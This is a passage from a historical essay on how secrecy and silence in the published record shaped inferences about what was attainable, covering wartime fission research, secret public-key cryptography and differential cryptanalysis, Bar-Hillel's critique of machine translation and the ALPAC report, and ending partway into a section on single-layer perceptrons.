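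The French refused. Joliot disliked secrecy, and his group feared losing credit and funding to others who published. They had also read an American press release that wrongly said their discovery confirmed one already announced by a group in Washington. That group had seen only the few neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The Columbia papers went to press, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about it, and by 29 April officials had held a conference on uranium.

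Once war began, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard sent the Physical Review a paper on a graphite reactor and asked the editor to delay it. He also put pressure on the government by proposing to publish the paper unless officials supported the work. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper which predicted that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could also split. That element, plutonium, was later used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

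In June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step towards that element without realising its importance for fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and offered to have a committee check papers on fission before they appeared. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything that American journals printed on the subject, without any government official taking part.

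By then the physicists had published the discoveries that made a bomb conceivable but withheld most of those that showed how to make one, as this selection from Weart's list shows.

| Finding | Date | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Yes |
| Fission releases two or three neutrons | Spring 1939 | Yes |
| Uranium-235 is the isotope that splits | 1939 | Yes |
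| A reactor will work with a suitable moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | No |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor can produce plutonium | Spring 1940 | No |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940 | No |

Someone who searched the journals in 1941 could therefore have read them expertly and still found none of the last four. The publication chance, u, fell from close to 1 in the spring of 1939 to close to zero fifteen months later, though many of the same people were doing the work.

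### The graphite measurements

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, who ran the physics department, then asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. The German project relied on heavy water instead and never had enough. Soviet and British scientists also paid little attention to carbon at first. Fermi's figure could have turned all three countries' scientists toward carbon.

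The usual story is that Bothe mistakenly left air gaps between his graphite bricks and did not realise that the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes this. According to a summary by the journal publisher EPJ, the paper argues that American manufacturers could make very pure graphite from petroleum coke, while German graphite came from coal and contained more boron, and that both sides used wrong figures for how carbon affects neutrons. It concludes that the Germans responded rationally to the materials they had.

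If they are right, Bothe's mistake matters less, but withholding the paper may still have mattered. The Germans would have learned from a published figure far below Bothe's that pure carbon worked and that they should look for something wrong with their samples. Such a figure would have been close to an existence proof. The Germans would still have had to make purer graphite in wartime, and nobody can say how long that would have taken. Specialists also disagree about whether Bothe's graphite was useless. One later analysis found no fault with his experiment and calculated that a reactor built with such graphite would have run.

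Other historians think the moderator mattered less to the German failure. Mark Walker, who studied the project's secret reports, concluded that a new weapon had low priority as long as Germany seemed to be winning. More recent work suggests that the scientists themselves avoided making progress, even towards a reactor. If either account is right, a paper from Columbia would probably have made less difference than Weart supposes.

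The German physicists rejected graphite because of a measurement, which is usually a better reason than not having seen a paper recommending it. But they had measured only a particular batch of graphite, and they drew a conclusion from it about carbon in general.

### Flyorov's inference

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear subjects. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, so he knew how active the field had been. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flyorov was born in 1913"), he concluded that Western scientists were working secretly on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to start building an atomic bomb.

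Flyorov was right about the secret work. Suppose he had initially thought there was a 20% chance that it was going on, an 80% chance that papers would stop appearing if it was, and a 10% chance that they would stop if it was not. Their disappearance would then have raised his estimate from 20% to 67%.

It is harder to say what the silence implied about whether a bomb was attainable. In the formula from the first section, silence can never raise the probability that X is attainable, because nobody can publish a working method that does not exist. But physicists also publish measurements, theories and failures, and these would normally keep appearing even if a bomb were impossible. When all of them stop, the formula needs two more quantities. Let d be the chance that, if a bomb is attainable, Western physicists had by then found results that pointed to one. Let c be the chance that they would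 stop publishing on the subject if they had found such results, and s the chance that they would stop if they had not. Then

likelihood ratio = [d·c + (1 − d)·s] / s = 1 − d + d·c/s

The silence raises the probability of a bomb whenever c is larger than s. With d at 0.5, c at 0.8 and s at 0.1, the ratio is 4.5, which raises a prior of 50% to 82%. If s is 1 and c is 1 − u·r, the expression becomes 1 − d·u·r, as before.

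The result depends heavily on s, and there were reasons to think s was fairly high. War takes physicists away from their usual research, though a reader could check for this, because there would be fewer papers on other subjects too. Physicists might also keep quiet as a precaution. Szilard asked for secrecy before anyone knew whether fission released neutrons, and Breit's committee began work two and a half years before the first reactor ran. If s is 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability rises only to 60%. The missing papers were therefore better evidence that Western physicists were worried about a bomb than that a bomb would work.

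In a field where people have never published, such as secret government cryptography, s is close to 1 and silence hardly raises the probability. s is also higher for AI laboratories, which may stop publishing for commercial reasons whether or not they have found anything important.

Soviet intelligence had its own reports of the Western project, and in 1943 the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front to work on the Soviet one. Breit's committee could have made his inference harder by approving more of the harmless papers for publication. It approved some at first, but Flyorov found none in the journals he saw.

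## Public-key cryptography: a method known in secret before it was published

Physicists hid their work on fission because of a war, but government cryptographers have nearly always hidden theirs. In 1975, someone who had read everything published about codes would have concluded that two people cannot communicate secretly unless they first share a secret key. But in 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found a way to do it without a shared key.

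### Why a shared key seemed necessary

A cipher combines a general procedure with a key, the information that determines how the procedure works on a given occasion. In Caesar's cipher, the procedure is to move each letter along the alphabet, and the key is the number of places. Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient had to agree on the key beforehand, through a channel that nobody else could tap.

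Distributing keys was expensive. Singh writes in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that banks sent dispatch riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, and that the US government moved tons of keys around the world every day. Diffie and Hellman (1976) point out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that n people form (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a network of 1,000 people who all wanted to talk privately would need almost half a million keys.

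James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ that protected British communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, a memoir he wrote in 1987, he recalls that the need for a shared secret "was obvious to everyone, including me". An eavesdropper hears everything the recipient hears, so unless the recipient knows something the eavesdropper doesn't, the eavesdropper can work out whatever the recipient can. The recipient must therefore have a secret, and it seemed that the secret would be useless unless the sender had it too. Ellis adds that there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible".

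Cryptographers thought they had a reason to consider public-key cryptography impossible, although nobody had proved that it was. Their belief did not come from a failed search for a method, and it kept the chance of finding one close to zero.

### Ellis's existence proof

In the 1960s Ellis came across a Bell Telephone report from October 1944 that described a way to protect a telephone call. The recipient adds noise to the line while the sender speaks. An eavesdropper hears speech buried in noise, but the recipient, who made the noise, can subtract it. The system was impractical, but it showed the flaw in the obvious argument, which was the assumption that the recipient only listens. A recipient who helps to scramble the message can have a secret that the sender never learns.

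Ellis wondered in bed one night whether this could work with ordinary encryption, and he says the proof took only a few minutes. He set it out in a secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. The proof uses three enormous look-up tables and allows the eavesdropper to have copies of all three.

1. The recipient chooses a random number k, looks it up in the first table, and sends the entry, x, to the sender.
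2. The sender looks up the message p in column x of the second table and sends back the entry, z.
3. The recipient looks up z and k in the third table and finds p.

Whoever compiles the tables makes the third by reversing each column of the second and filing it under the k that leads to that column. The entries in the first two tables are in random order, so an eavesdropper who knows x and z has to search them one at a time. If the numbers are 100 bits long, that could mean checking about 10³⁰ entries. But the second table would then have about 10⁶⁰ entries, so nobody could build it. Ellis argued that every cipher machine is equivalent to some table, so a real machine might behave like these tables. He stressed that he had only an existence theorem.

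The old belief was partly right. As Diffie and Hellman later noted, the public information in any such system determines the secret, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possibility. Ellis had shown only that a system could make this search impractically long.

In his report he also considered what a practical version would need and suggested, among other things, a calculation that people could reverse only if they could also reverse some other function. Attempts along these lines had failed but had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times", and he saw no reason to think the task impossible. He sounds less sure in the memoir, where he says there was always a chance that they "were trying to break some subtle law of mathematics".

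### From existence proof to method

Ellis left the search for a practical method to others because, he says, his number theory was weak. Nobody at GCHQ found one for nearly four years. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, some of those who had tried and failed thought there had to be "some reason why it wasn't possible".

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. Within six weeks his mentor, Nick Patterson, described the problem to him in mathematical terms. Cocks saw that he needed a function that was easy to calculate but hard to undo, and he thought of multiplying two large primes. He worked out the basis of a method at home that night, and Singh says it took him less than an hour. He told Chalkdust he "hadn't quite realised" how many people had already tried.

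*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes the method in about a page. The recipient chooses two primes, P and Q, and sends their product N to the sender. To encrypt a number, the sender raises it to the power N, divides by N and keeps the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 5, N is 15. To send the number 7, the sender divides 7¹⁵ by 15 and transmits the remainder, 13. The recipient cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves 2, and also divides 13 by 3, which leaves 1. The number sent must be 7, because it is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3.

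The recipient needs to know the primes to choose the right powers for decrypting (here the third and the first). The number 15 is easy to factorise, but Cocks estimated that factorising N takes about N^(1/4) steps, or roughly 10²⁵ for a 100-digit number. His method followed the suggestion in Ellis's report, with multiplication as the other function an eavesdropper would have to reverse.

The earlier failures at GCHQ were therefore weak evidence that no method existed. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people without the right mathematics each had a 1% chance of finding a method if one existed, and that a number theorist had a 50% chance. If the prior probability that a method existed was 50%, the ten failures together would lower it only to about 47%, while a single failure by the number theorist would lower it to 33%.

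A couple of months after Cocks, his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, which he described in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson 1974). The sender and the recipient each scramble the message by raising it to a secret power. The order of these steps does not matter, so each can later undo their own. The method takes three transmissions. Williamson then thought of a simpler scheme but did not write it up until August 1976. He explains in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson 1976) that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove that his first method was secure.

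GCHQ did not use Cocks's method at the time. Ellis had wanted to save money, and Cocks agrees that the necessary hardware would have been too slow and expensive. Williamson estimated that his simpler scheme would take a minicomputer about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key.

### A key exchange with small numbers

Williamson's simpler scheme is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, after the two Americans who published it. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the modulus 23 and the base 5. They will divide the result of each calculation by 23 and keep the remainder.

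| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a secret number | 7 | 3 |
| Raise 5 to that power | 5⁷ = 78,125, remainder 17 | 5³ = 125, remainder 10 |
| Send the remainder openly | sends 17 | sends 10 |
| Raise the number received to the secret power | 10⁷ = 10,000,000, remainder 14 | 17³ = 4,913, remainder 14 |

Both now have the number 14, which neither of them sent, and can use it as a key for an ordinary cipher. They get the same answer because each has in effect raised 5 to the power 7 × 3. An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 17 and 10, but to calculate the key as Alice or Bob did, she must find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17 or 10 when divided by 23.

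With a modulus of 23, she can try all the powers in a minute or two. Diffie and Hellman considered a modulus just below 2²⁰⁰, which has about 60 digits. Alice and Bob then need at most 400 multiplications for each power, but the best method Diffie and Hellman knew for recovering a secret number takes about 10³⁰ operations.

### The open rediscovery

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, knew nothing of the British work. They suggested the possibility of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976 and published the key exchange that November. They also described a more powerful system, in which each person publishes one key for encrypting and keeps another secret for decrypting, but called the problem of building one "still largely open". Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT solved it in a memo dated 4 April 1977. Their method, RSA, is a slightly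 more general version of Cocks's.

GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's note. Researchers working publicly went from the conference paper to RSA in ten months. A likely reason is that any mathematician could read about the published problem, whereas nobody solved Ellis's until GCHQ hired a number theorist and somebody told him about it.

Researchers working in the open did not always recognise a method when they saw one, though. Ralph Merkle had proposed one as a student at Berkeley in autumn 1974, and his lecturer rejected it. *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* describes a scheme in which one person sends the other N puzzles, each of which contains a different label and key and takes about N steps to solve. The second person solves one at random and announces its label. An eavesdropper has to solve half the puzzles on average to find the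 right one. If N is a million, the two correspondents do about a million steps of work each, and the eavesdropper does about 500 billion.

Merkle submitted the paper to the Communications of the ACM, a leading computing journal, in August 1975. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, Merkle quotes an anonymous referee who objected that "it is extremely dangerous to transmit key information in the clear". The editor, Graham (1975), rejected the paper, saying she was bothered by its lack of references to earlier work. She asked whether anyone else had investigated the approach and, if they had rejected it, why. That question would have been a good one in a field where people had looked for such methods, but Merkle had no references to give because nobody had published on the subject. Graham also asked whether an enemy with many code-breakers working in parallel would be deterred, a fair objection to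 this particular method. The journal published the paper in April 1978.

GCHQ was about to reveal its own work in 1987, but according to Singh, the embarrassment over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs, made it more cautious. Cocks finally announced the work on 18 December 1997, a month after Ellis died. The British dates come from papers that GCHQ itself released, so outsiders have to take them partly on trust. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts considered it valid.

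### Differential cryptanalysis

The second case is a method of breaking ciphers. A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted as a national standard in 1977. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. But Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, says in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had strengthened DES against it.

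The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of two messages that differ in a chosen way. DES repeatedly mixes bits of the key into the message with an operation called exclusive or, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Mixing the same key bits into both messages doesn't change the difference between them, so the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. DES then passes the bits through small tables meant to disguise such patterns, but they do so imperfectly. In one table, a certain input difference produces one particular output difference for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, when an even spread would give two. By following likely differences through all 16 rounds of DES, the attacker can eventually deduce the key.

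The IBM team chose the tables to keep these patterns weak, so the attack on DES needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the secret key. Coppersmith considers this infeasible.

IBM kept the design criteria secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, because publishing them would have revealed the attack. According to SolarSPELL's summary of the journalist Steven Levy's account, the NSA asked for the secrecy. Some of the method's ideas appeared in Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed.

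A careful reader could have found a clue in DES itself, because its tables resist the attack much better than random ones would. Researchers worked out several of the design criteria from the published tables, but the purpose of those criteria was hard to see without knowing the attack.

People trust practical ciphers largely because they know of no method for breaking them, so this case matters for more than one cipher. Diffie and Hellman explain that mathematical proofs of security had a poor record, so cryptographers came to judge a cipher by whether skilled attackers had failed to break it. RSA likewise depends on nobody having found a fast way to factorise large numbers. Merkle called modern ciphers unbreakable in practice but added that anyone who had broken them was "maintaining a discreet silence". Between 1974 and 1990 a designer who relied on published attacks could not have known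 to defend against differential cryptanalysis.

### How far the open literature lagged

| Result | Known in secret | In the open literature | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared key is needed | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Any usable method | November 1973 | November 1976 | 3 years |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
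| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |

Anyone who concluded from the open literature that nobody had a usable way to communicate without a shared key would therefore have been wrong for three years. The three-month delay for the key exchange is misleading. Ellis says that Williamson thought of the exchange long before he wrote it down, but Diffie and Hellman's paper had reached the journal on 3 June, two months before Williamson's was finished.

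The table can include only secrets that have come out. If an agency still has a method that nobody outside has rediscovered, that delay is still growing, so the typical delay is probably longer than these figures suggest. But secret researchers were not ahead in everything. Ellis says GCHQ had not anticipated a public-key scheme that Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977, though the scheme's security turned out to be weak.

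A reader in 1975 could have allowed for secrecy without knowing anything about GCHQ. Diffie and Hellman wrote of "a nearly total government monopoly", so the publication chance, u, was close to zero for most people able to find a method. Suppose that, if a method was attainable, secret researchers had a 50% chance of finding it by then and open researchers had a 10% chance, independently of each other. Only the open researchers would have published, so with u and r at 0.95 for them, the silence would lower the probability that a method was attainable from 50% to about 48%. The reader should also have thought that, if a method was attainable, there was about an even chance that somebody already had it.

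## Machine translation: Bar-Hillel's argument that it could not be fully automatic

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a computer working alone could not translate as well as a qualified person, and that anyone who wanted practical results should stop trying to make it do so. He knew the field as well as anybody. He recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full time, at a cost of about $3 million a year. Some groups were slow to publish, but few had the cryptographers' reasons for secrecy. Bar-Hillel had visited nearly all the main American groups, so he would probably have known if any of them had found a working method.

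### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel called the goal "fully automatic high quality translation", meaning translation as good as an average qualified translator's, mistakes included, with nobody editing the text before or afterwards. In his main example, Little John finally finds the toy box he has been looking for, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually needs a different word for each. Anyone who reads English well sees at once that John's box was in a playpen. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

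Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which the story does not mention. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that looking at enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. Neighbouring words can also mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby will interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misinterpret "The inkstand was in the pen".

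Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But he thought that as long as they occurred sometimes, a translation service that promised human quality would have to employ an editor.

He also warned against judging the remaining work by early progress. A program might cut the possible English versions of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, which looks like most of the job. He expected the rest to take many times as much effort, and a few per cent of the problems to be impossible to solve.

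### From the diagnosis to the inference

Colleagues who heard this argument usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, a requirement he called "utterly chimerical". He explained that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when needed instead of storing them. He accepted that a machine might make such inferences, but wrote that there was "so far no serious proposal" for making it do so under the same circumstances as a person.

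Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but his inference that no program could have this knowledge was much weaker. The infinite number of facts is no obstacle if people don't store them all either, since a computer that has stored the number eight can easily work out that it is more than five. Without the appeal to infinity, his argument rested on missing methods. Since nobody had proposed a way for a machine to draw the right inferences at the right time, he concluded that no machine would.

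Bar-Hillel stated his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the *Demonstration* he mostly says that fully automatic translation will not come "in the foreseeable future". In the main survey, to which the *Demonstration* is an appendix, he calls his argument almost a full proof that it is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". But he also wrote in the survey that he did not believe machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", and he predicted that the MIT group would have to study learning machines if it kept to its goal. So he could imagine a kind of program that his argument did not clearly rule out.

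The search up to 1960 had also been small. If the number of researchers grew steadily from about three in 1952 to 225 at the end of 1958, they had done roughly 750 person-years of work, most of it on dictionaries and hand-written grammatical rules. Suppose they had only a 5% chance of finding a method based on learning with the computers they had, even if one was attainable. With u and r at 0.95, their failure would lower a 50% prior that such a method was attainable only to 49%. Their failure was much better evidence against the methods they were trying.

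Human translators show that a physical system can choose the right meaning, which is an existence proof of a sort. Bar-Hillel mentions them only as a contrast with machines. Because a brain is not an electronic computer, human translators did not prove him wrong, but they should have made him more hesitant to write "altogether".

### What ALPAC examined

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which paid for most of the research on machine translation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is mainly about whether the US government needed machine translation, and the committee found that it did not. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 translators were looking for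 work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

Machine translation was not saving money either. The Air Force ran a system that translated about 100,000 Russian words a day, but people had to edit its output. The edited translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators. Documents took 109 days on average. In tests with physics texts, readers of the unedited output worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

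ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The committee did not call it impossible. It wrote that nobody could rule out rapid success, but that this was "very unlikely". It also quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical one day, but thought it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would acquire the necessary basic knowledge.

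In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) finds several faults in the report. The committee printed recent samples from four systems, two of them still experimental, beside cleaner sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and invited readers to notice the decline. But the 1954 system was designed for a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate an article they had not been prepared for. In an experiment, the committee also had translators edit machine output. Eight found this harder than translating, eight easier, and six about the same, yet the report's main text quotes at length a translator who disliked it.

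### How far the report caused the cuts

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. He also notes that some projects had already stopped by then. The universities of Washington and Michigan ended theirs in 1962, and Harvard ended its project in 1964. Georgetown University, which had the largest American group, received no funding after 1963. Two other projects continued after the report, one at Wayne State University until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975.

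The committee's own list of grants does not show that funders were generally cutting back before it reported. The table gives funding from the two largest funders, in millions of dollars. The NSF column totals individual grants by date and excludes money transferred from other agencies.

| Year | Air Force (fiscal year) | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
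| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| 1965 | 0.68 | 0.54 (to June) |

Air Force spending fell by more than half after 1960 and then jumped in 1964, while the NSF's grants grew every year from 1960 to 1964. These figures are rough because some of the money went to linguistics or computer equipment. ALPAC's total for about ten years was $20 million, but Hutchins thinks that American research on machine translation may have received only $12 million to $13 million of it. Still, the yearly figures suggest that ALPAC's report did more than confirm a decision the agencies had already made, at least at the NSF.

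Bar-Hillel's argument is harder to blame. He had sent an early version of his critique, *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), to the US Office of Naval Research, and the Navy then raised its spending on machine translation from $50,000 in 1961 to $150,000 in 1964. He may have influenced ALPAC indirectly, since one of its members, Anthony Oettinger, had written in 1963 that he agreed with the critique's main points. The committee also quoted Yngve, who had told colleagues that machines would have to "understand" what they translated, which is close to Bar-Hillel's diagnosis. But its recommendations rested mostly on prices and the surplus of translators, and would have made sense without Bar-Hillel's argument.

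### How later systems got the missing knowledge

Researchers eventually stopped trying to write the knowledge down. Around 1990 a group at IBM built a system that learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate an English sentence e, a statistical system of this kind looks for the French sentence f that makes

P(f) × P(e | f)

as large as possible. The first factor is how likely the French sentence is in its own right, estimated from French text. The second is how likely a translator would be to produce the English sentence from it, estimated from pairs of translated sentences.

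In French, a writing pen is a *stylo* and a playpen is a *parc*, which can also mean a park. Suppose *stylo* corresponds to "pen" in English 90% of the time and *parc* only 2% of the time, but *dans le parc* is 100 times as common in French as *dans le stylo*. Multiplying these figures gives *parc* a score of 0.02 × 100 = 2 and *stylo* a score of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the system correctly chooses *parc* for "The box was in the pen." But it does so mainly because French texts often mention parks, and if it looks at only three words at a time, it will also choose *parc* for "The ink was in the pen." Early statistical systems looked at only a few neighbouring words, so they often made the kind of mistake Bar-Hillel had described.

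Neural systems, which Google adopted for its translation service in 2016, can use much more of the context. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the list to fit the other words in the passage, so "pen" gets different numbers near a toy box than near ink. During training, the system predicts a human translation one word at a time, and a procedure changes the network slightly to make the correct word more likely. After many millions of examples, the network reflects which things people put inside other things, even though nobody has entered facts such as the size of a playpen.

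Large language models learn in much the same way, but mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text rather than in translations. They can therefore pick up facts about toys and furniture from stories, catalogues and advice to parents, and use them when translating. This comes fairly close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel dismissed, except that nobody had to compile it. Weaver was also partly right, because although the words around "pen" are not enough to settle its meaning, a machine can learn what else it needs from a huge amount of other text.

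Current language models translate the sentence about the box correctly, but that is weak evidence by itself, because linguists have discussed the example for decades and the answer was probably in the models' training data. A better test uses pairs of less famous sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "too small". A French translator has to know what "it" refers to, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. By 2019 a language model could correctly identify what the pronoun referred to in about 90% of a standard set of 273 such sentences, though it may have got some of them right through word associations.

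### Machine translation in 2025 and 2026

In 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Others soon found that professional translators preferred the human translations when they judged whole documents instead of single sentences. A system can translate every sentence acceptably and still use different names for the same person or product.

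The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main shared evaluation. Its 2024 report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), was subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to testing on easy texts. The 2025 organisers invited systems for 30 language pairs, chose harder texts, presented them as whole documents and had professional annotators judge the results for about half of the pairs. A lower score than in earlier years might therefore mean only that the test was harder.

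Automatic scores need caution for a different reason. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that their ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic quality measure to pick one. Such a system may score well on the measure without producing better translations for readers, so the organisers treat the human evaluation as the official result.

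Some remaining errors involve expressions whose meaning is not the sum of their words, such as "kick the bucket" or "give up". *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) finds that English sentences containing them tend to be translated worse. The paper checked this against human scores for the top four systems in each language pair from 2017 to 2024. WMT (2026) planned to test whether systems can keep to a glossary, choose between formal and informal address, translate a web page without breaking its code, and reproduce the style of a writer who uses spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu". Most of these tasks are very different from choosing between two senses of "pen".

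Thirty language pairs are also a small sample, since people speak about 7,000 languages. Systems that learn from text do worse on languages with little of it, and many languages have hardly any in digital form.

### Bar-Hillel's claim at its three strengths

Bar-Hillel was right that the means available in 1960 were not enough for fully automatic translation as good as a qualified person's. Hand-written rules never reached that standard across ordinary texts, and the computers of the time could not have stored the data for a statistical system, let alone trained a large neural network.

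Bar-Hillel's claim held as a forecast for more than fifty years. He gave no date, but "the foreseeable future" can hardly mean longer than that. Some of his opponents made much worse forecasts. Erwin Reifler, who led the group in Seattle, thought the remaining linguistic problems would soon be solved for several important languages. In 1967 the director of Georgetown's project predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years.

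Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen". It is less clear whether anyone has achieved fully automatic, high-quality translation, and the answer depends on the languages and the text. For a news story in a widely used language, the best systems probably match his standard of an average translator who sometimes makes mistakes. A careful customer still needs a human translator for a contract or for a language with little written material.

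Bar-Hillel opposed programs that resolve ambiguous words by frequency and produce smooth text that is right about 95% of the time, because readers would not notice the other 5%. He called this low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". His warning applies better to modern systems than to those of his day, because neural systems usually write fluently even when they mistranslate, and a reader who doesn't know the original language may have no reason to suspect an error.

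### Was it reasonable to stop paying?

ALPAC had good reasons to recommend less money for practical machine translation. The government was paying more for worse translations, and the people who knew the subject best could not say when it would improve. Learning to translate from text required large digital collections of translations and much faster computers, which came mostly from work outside machine translation. More money for hand-written rules in 1966 would probably not have produced either much sooner.

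Hutchins agrees that the committee was right to be sceptical of the systems it saw, but criticises it for considering only what American scientists and agencies needed, mainly translations from Russian, and ignoring international business. Few of those scientists needed to read foreign languages, because about three quarters of the physics papers in one survey were already in English. A committee in Japan or Europe could have accepted the same technical evidence and reached a different decision, and researchers there continued to make progress.

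The report also discouraged people who had never asked for government money. Hutchins says it convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless, and that for years an interest in it was "almost shameful". ALPAC had claimed much less. It wanted the government to support linguistics as a science, including work on statistics and experiments in translation, and its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computer-based research on language. That was well above the $1.5 million the NSF had granted for machine translation and related work in 1964.

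## Multilayer neural networks: a training method in print but overlooked

The neural networks that now translate text have many layers, but in the 1960s nobody who built neural networks knew a good way to train more than one layer. In 1969 the MIT computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert guessed that adding trainable layers would not help. Parts of a training method were already in print, and a student wrote up a complete version by 1974, but most of the people who needed it did not hear of it until 1986.

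### What a single layer cannot compute

A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built one around 1960, with 400 photocells to take in an image. Whenever its answer was wrong, a rule adjusted the weights. Rosenblatt proved that if any weights perform a task correctly, his rule will find such weights after a finite number of corrections.

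Some tasks have no such weights. The simplest is "exclusive-or", where the answer should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t.

| Inputs | Correct output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | 1 | a > t |
| 0, 1 | 1 | b > t |
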